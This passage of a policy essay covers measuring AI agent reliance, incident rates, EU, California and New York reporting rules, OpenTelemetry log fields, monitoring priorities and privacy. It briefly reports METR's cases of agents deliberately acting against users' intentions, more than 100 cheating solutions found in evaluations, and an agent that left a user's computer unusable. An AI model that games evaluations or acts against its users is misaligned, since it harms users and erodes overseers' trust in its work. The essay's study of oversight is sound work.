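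An insurer that set premiums using the average incident rate across all users, including those only trying agents out, could lose a lot of money. Suppose that average is 0.2 incidents per 1,000 tasks and each incident costs $500. The insurer would expect a firm with 10,000 tasks a year to have two incidents and $1,000 in claims. But if the firm uses its agent only for real work, where the true rate is 1 per 1,000, it would have about ten incidents and $5,000 in claims. Firms that rely most on agents also have the most reason to buy insurance, so the insurer would underestimate claims more often than if its customers were a random sample of users.

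### Tests in the incident count

Tests can also inflate the number of incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own capability evaluations, 24 came from public sources, and two came from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes that most of the public cases happened during real use. The list helps show what agents can do, and METR doesn't present it as a rate. Dividing all 44 cases by the number of real tasks would inflate the rate, because it would include incidents from tests but leave the tests out of the task count.

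METR also included only the most interesting cases from its evaluations, in which it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Dividing that count by the number of attempts METR checked would give a rate, but it would probably be higher than the rate in ordinary work, because evaluators choose difficult tasks and look closely for misbehaviour.

Public databases mix tests with real harm too. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had responded badly to people at risk of self-harm, they found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 described individual people who had harmed themselves or considered it. Three described safety tests, and three were general reports, such as an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Software estimated the number of harmful conversations behind each entry,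 and the totals were two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the 2025 total came from two of the general reports.

Even a company with full records may struggle to separate tests from production use. Anthropic couldn't do so in its sample of tool calls. The simplest solution is for testers to label their sessions before they start. If a security team runs 5,000 attempts to make an agent leak passwords and succeeds 50 times, the company can report a 1% success rate for those attacks and leave both numbers out of the rate for real work.

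## Monitoring rules and agent logs: what overseers can see

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require, or will soon require, some AI companies to report serious incidents. None of these laws requires companies to report how much people use their systems or rely on them. To calculate an incident rate or learn where people depend on an agent, an overseer has to look in the agent's logs, which several companies may hold.

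### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Many of its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The bookkeeper's invoicing agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires companies that provide high-risk systems to monitor them after release by collecting and analysing data on their performance throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't name any measure of use. The Commission could still include one in the guidance it must issue by 2 September 2027, which will contain a template for monitoring plans.

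Providers also have to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* generally gives them 15 days after they become aware of an incident, but only 10 days if someone has died and two days for the most disruptive cases, such as serious damage to the running of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and assess the risk, but it doesn't have to report how many people were using the system.

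Incident reporting under Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. But a few days before that, an amending law postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment didn't postpone Articles 72 and 73, so they are formally in force, but companies will probably have little to report under them before December 2027.

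Since 2 August 2025, a separate rule has required the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models, which power many agents, to track, document and report serious incidents (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule a year later, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Companies can comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Measure 3.5 commits signatories to gather information about a model's capabilities, behaviour and effects after release. It lists 11 possible methods, including user feedback, rewards for finding faults and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Signatories must consider the list, but they do not have to use any particular method.

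Two other parts of the Code come closer to requiring a measure of use. Before releasing a model, a company has to describe to the EU's AI Office how people have used it and how the company expects them to use it. The company also has to update its report if a material change in use undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. It can't recognise such a change without measuring use, but the Code doesn't specify how to measure it or how large a change has to be to count as material. When the number of weekly Codex users in legal departments grew 108-fold, OpenAI could have called that material because legal work is sensitive, or immaterial because lawyers still did so little of their AI work on Codex.

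Incident reports under the Code cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the root cause, along with any related patterns the company has noticed, such as data on near misses. But the reports don't have to include the number of tasks, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Such incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than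 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Large developers must also send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. These summaries could reveal something about how a company's employees use its models, but they needn't include how many employees depend on an agent.

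New York's RAISE Act will apply from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as similarly narrow, covering a few developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control.

| Rule | Applies from | What companies must do | Measure of use required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | August 2026, but with little effect before December 2027 | Monitor high-risk systems | No |
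| AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026, but with little effect before December 2027 | Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Report serious incidents involving the most capable models | No |
| Code of Practice, Measure 3.5 | Voluntary | Monitor the most capable models | No, though another measure requires a description of use |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents | No |
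| New York, RAISE Act | 2027 | Report the most serious incidents | No |

Incident reports are still useful without a measure of use, because investigators can find the cause of one disaster without knowing how common such disasters are. But these laws also don't cover some of the harm that reliance creates. If an agent that prepares a company's payroll stops working for two days and 1,000 people get their wages late, the delay probably doesn't meet any of these thresholds.

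### One task in a log

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for how software records its own activity. In OpenTelemetry, the record of one task is a trace, made up of timed steps called spans. The bookkeeper's trace for a Friday would have one span for the agent's whole run. That span would contain another for each request to the AI model and each tool call, such as opening the timesheet folder.

In 2025, OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents were still in development. They provided standard names for the conversation, the agent, the model, the tool and the number of tokens. A general OpenTelemetry field recorded whether software was running in test or production. OpenTelemetry had no standard field for who reviewed a result or whether anyone kept it, so organisations that wanted to record these had to add their own.

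Seven fields would help separate trial use from reliance. The table shows what they might contain when a developer tests the invoicing agent, when the bookkeeper is in her first month with it and still makes the real invoices herself, and when she later sends its invoices to clients.

| Field | Developer's test | Practice invoices | Invoices sent to clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | New for each run | New each Friday | New each Friday |
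| Environment | Test | Production | Production |
| Permissions | Made-up timesheets | Real timesheets and files | Real timesheets and files |
| Effect outside a sandbox (an isolated test area) | None | Saves real files | Saves real files |
| Reviewer | Automated check | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper |
| Result | Deleted | Deleted after comparison | Sent, one after a correction |
| Recurrence | 200 runs in a day | Four Fridays | Every Friday for a year |

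The environment field records which version of the software was used, not the user's purpose. It therefore identifies the developer's test, but not the practice invoices or the holiday a man planned and never intended to take, because both were done in the production version.

The agent does the same work in the last two columns. It saves the invoices and stops, and the bookkeeper decides whether to send them. In the first few weeks, only her email or accounts would show the difference. Later, recurrence helps tell the two cases apart, but only if the log gives the task an identifier that stays the same from week to week.

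Together, the seven fields show only that she handed over the task and used the result. To learn about her dependence on the agent, the firm could add an eighth field recording what she did whenever a scheduled run failed, such as waiting until Monday, typing the invoices herself or sending them late.

### Who can see each field

Suppose one company provides the AI model, a second builds the invoicing agent on top of it, and the bookkeeper's firm uses the agent.

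| Field | Model provider | Product maker | Bookkeeper's firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | Only if the product maker passes it on | Yes | If the product lets customers export it |
| Environment | Only if the product maker labels its tests | Yes for its own tests, rarely for a customer's | Yes |
| Permissions | The tools on offer, but not always what they can reach | Mostly | Yes, because it grants them |
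| Effect outside a sandbox | Only what the tool reports back to the model | What its own software did | Yes, in its own systems |
| Reviewer | Rarely | Approvals inside the product | Yes, if staff record their checks |
| Result | Rarely | Only what happens inside the product | Yes, if it connects its records |
| Recurrence | Rarely | Yes for scheduled jobs | Yes |

The firm can see the most, but its records may be split across three unconnected programs, and they cover only its own staff. The model provider can compare thousands of firms but knows the least about what any of them did with the results. A company that makes both the model and the product, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, can combine the data from both, but it still can't see whether a client paid the invoice.

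The AI Act gives the job of monitoring mainly to providers. Article 72 allows them to use data from the organisations that deploy their systems, but it doesn't itself oblige those organisations to send any. A provider that wants to know whether people used its agent's work may have to ask its customers for a monthly count.

### Directing oversight by reliance

Suppose five of a company's 1,000 employees rely on an agent. Those five are the payroll team, and the agent prepares everyone's wages. A manager who sees only the 0.5% figure might wrongly decide that oversight can wait.

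Random checks would mostly miss errors in uncommon tasks such as payroll. If employees run 10,000 agent tasks a month and 200 of those are payroll tasks, a random sample of 100 will include about two payroll tasks. If one payroll task in 50 contains an error, there are about four payroll errors a month, and a monthly random sample will find one about every two years. Spending all 100 checks on payroll would find about two a month. Both estimates assume the checker spots every error in the tasks checked.

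Checking results doesn't help when the agent stops working, so the payroll team needs a fallback, such as a second supplier or a colleague who still knows how to run the payroll by hand. The company should test the fallback at the end of a month, when wages are due.

Mengesha and colleagues use the category "concentrating" for a similar pattern, in which fewer people face a risk but the harm to those who do is getting worse. They recommend targeted protection and an investigation into the cause. A loss of casual users, like the one ChatGPT Agent had, could look the same in crude usage data, but the payroll team would need protection in either case.

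Overseers can't find the people who rely on agents by looking for heavy users, because someone who uses an agent only to close the accounts each month may look like a light user. It would be more reliable to ask each department which work would stop if its agents failed on the worst possible day, and to check the answers at the next outage.

Reliance alone also isn't enough to set monitoring priorities. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends the strongest monitoring where the stakes are high, where people can't undo an action, and where an agent has broad abilities, such as choosing its own tools. These criteria are easier to apply than an estimate of reliance because permissions are usually on record. An agent that formats slides would rightly get low priority under them, even if a whole department depends on it.

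But the same framework lists summarising content as a low-stakes task. That is reasonable for a summary that someone skims out of curiosity. If a manager cancels a product because of an agent's summary of 200 complaints, the stakes are high. An overseer couldn't tell this from the agent's permissions and would have to know that the manager relied on the summary.

### The case for watching first-time use

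Some of the worst mistakes don't require any reliance on agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's machine that changed the system and left the computer unusable, which could happen to someone using an agent for the first time.

The first runs of a recurring task also deserve attention. If the bookkeeper's agent starts out with the wrong tax rate for Norwegian clients, it may repeat the mistake every Friday. An hour of careful review in the first week could prevent a year of wrong invoices. After ten months, the agent would already have produced about 40 batches.

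Watching every first attempt closely would cost too much, though. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents and, if badly calibrated, can overwhelm users or miss critical failures. Most trials are also low-stakes, closer to the imaginary holiday than to the ruined computer.

It is probably best to divide monitoring between software and people. Software can pause irreversible actions for everyone, including first-time users, since this check doesn't depend on why someone is using the agent. People can then spend their time reviewing the first runs of recurring tasks and work that others depend on. Reviewing work that others depend on becomes more important as experienced users stop approving each action, because a mistake may otherwise reach a client before anyone looks at it.

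### Privacy

A log detailed enough to show reliance can also expose sensitive details about clients and staff. Prompts may contain a client's debts or a colleague's illness. A manager could see from the reviewer field that the bookkeeper spends nine seconds on each invoice, and might hold that against her. Staff who worry about this may paste timesheets into a personal AI account instead, which is worse for clients' privacy and leaves the firm with no log.

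This objection applies more strongly to recording what people write than to recording the seven fields, none of which requires the text of a prompt. OpenTelemetry's 2025 conventions left out prompts and replies unless an organisation chose to record them. The reviewer field can also contain a role, such as "accounts", instead of a name, although the role would still identify the reviewer in a firm with one bookkeeper.

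Aggregation means reporting totals instead of individual records. The firm could tell the product maker that the agent prepared 48 invoices in a month, of which staff sent 46 unchanged and corrected two. These totals would give evidence that people used the results, and a base for calculating the error rate, without naming a client. But an investigator couldn't use them to find out why the two invoices were wrong.

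To keep that possibility open, Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers and deployers retain detailed records, such as activity logs and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. Public incident databases usually lack such records because they are sensitive. But the proposal is designed to explain incidents, and an investigator would have little reason to request the logs of thousands of Fridays when nothing went wrong, though overseers would still need the totals for those days.

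To avoid revealing individuals, a report can leave out any group below a minimum size, such as ten people. That rule would remove the five-person payroll team, which an overseer most needs to find. It can also fail to protect people in larger groups. If a report shows that seven of a department's 12 members rely on an agent, and the next month's report shows six of 11, anyone who knows who left can guess that this person relied on it. A product maker could partly avoid both problems by combining data on payroll teams from 40 companies and reporting less often. The payroll team's employer doesn't have that option, but it can ask the team directly.

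The third reply is to have an AI model label the sessions, much as Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity did in their studies, and show analysts only the totals. This protects people from curious analysts, but software still has to process the private text, and someone has to check a sample of the labels. The model also has only the session to work from, so it couldn't distinguish the bookkeeper's practice invoices from the ones she sent.

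### Independent access to the data

Most of the large datasets on agent use belong to companies that sell agents. These companies choose what counts as a user, which weeks to study and which results to publish. The figures may well be accurate, and several of the studies clearly state their limits, but outsiders can't recalculate the figures using a different definition of a user.

The rules on outside access mostly concern things other than usage records. The Code of Practice commits companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with the fewest safeguards, but it doesn't mention usage records. In California, the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests. The reports go to legislators and the governor, and companies may get trade secrets removed first, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the state will publish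 an annual report with anonymised totals of critical safety incidents only.

The EU's AI Office has had stronger powers since July 2026. The amending law generally puts it in charge of AI systems whose model and product come from the same company, which would include Codex and Claude Code. National authorities generally supervise agents that one company builds on another's model. The AI Office can order a company to give access to a system and to retain data, and it can appoint independent auditors. A company that supplies misleading information risks a fine. These powers could probably cover logs, but the AI Office can use them only to enforce the Act, so it may have no grounds to investigate how many people depend on an agent that isn't high-risk.

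An independent researcher could learn a lot without seeing any logs. They could choose 500 users at random from a list of anonymous account numbers and have the company forward them a short questionnaire asking whether they used the agent's last result and what they would have done without it. If 20% said they had used it, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, provided the people who replied were typical. The researcher could then compare the answers with the company's labels for the same accounts.

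A random sample of 500 would include only two or three people from a group that makes up 0.5% of users, so the researcher would need to send extra questionnaires to groups such as payroll teams. The company would also have to agree in advance not to block the results. The Code already has a similar rule for safety evaluators, whose findings a company normally can't delay for more than 30 business days.
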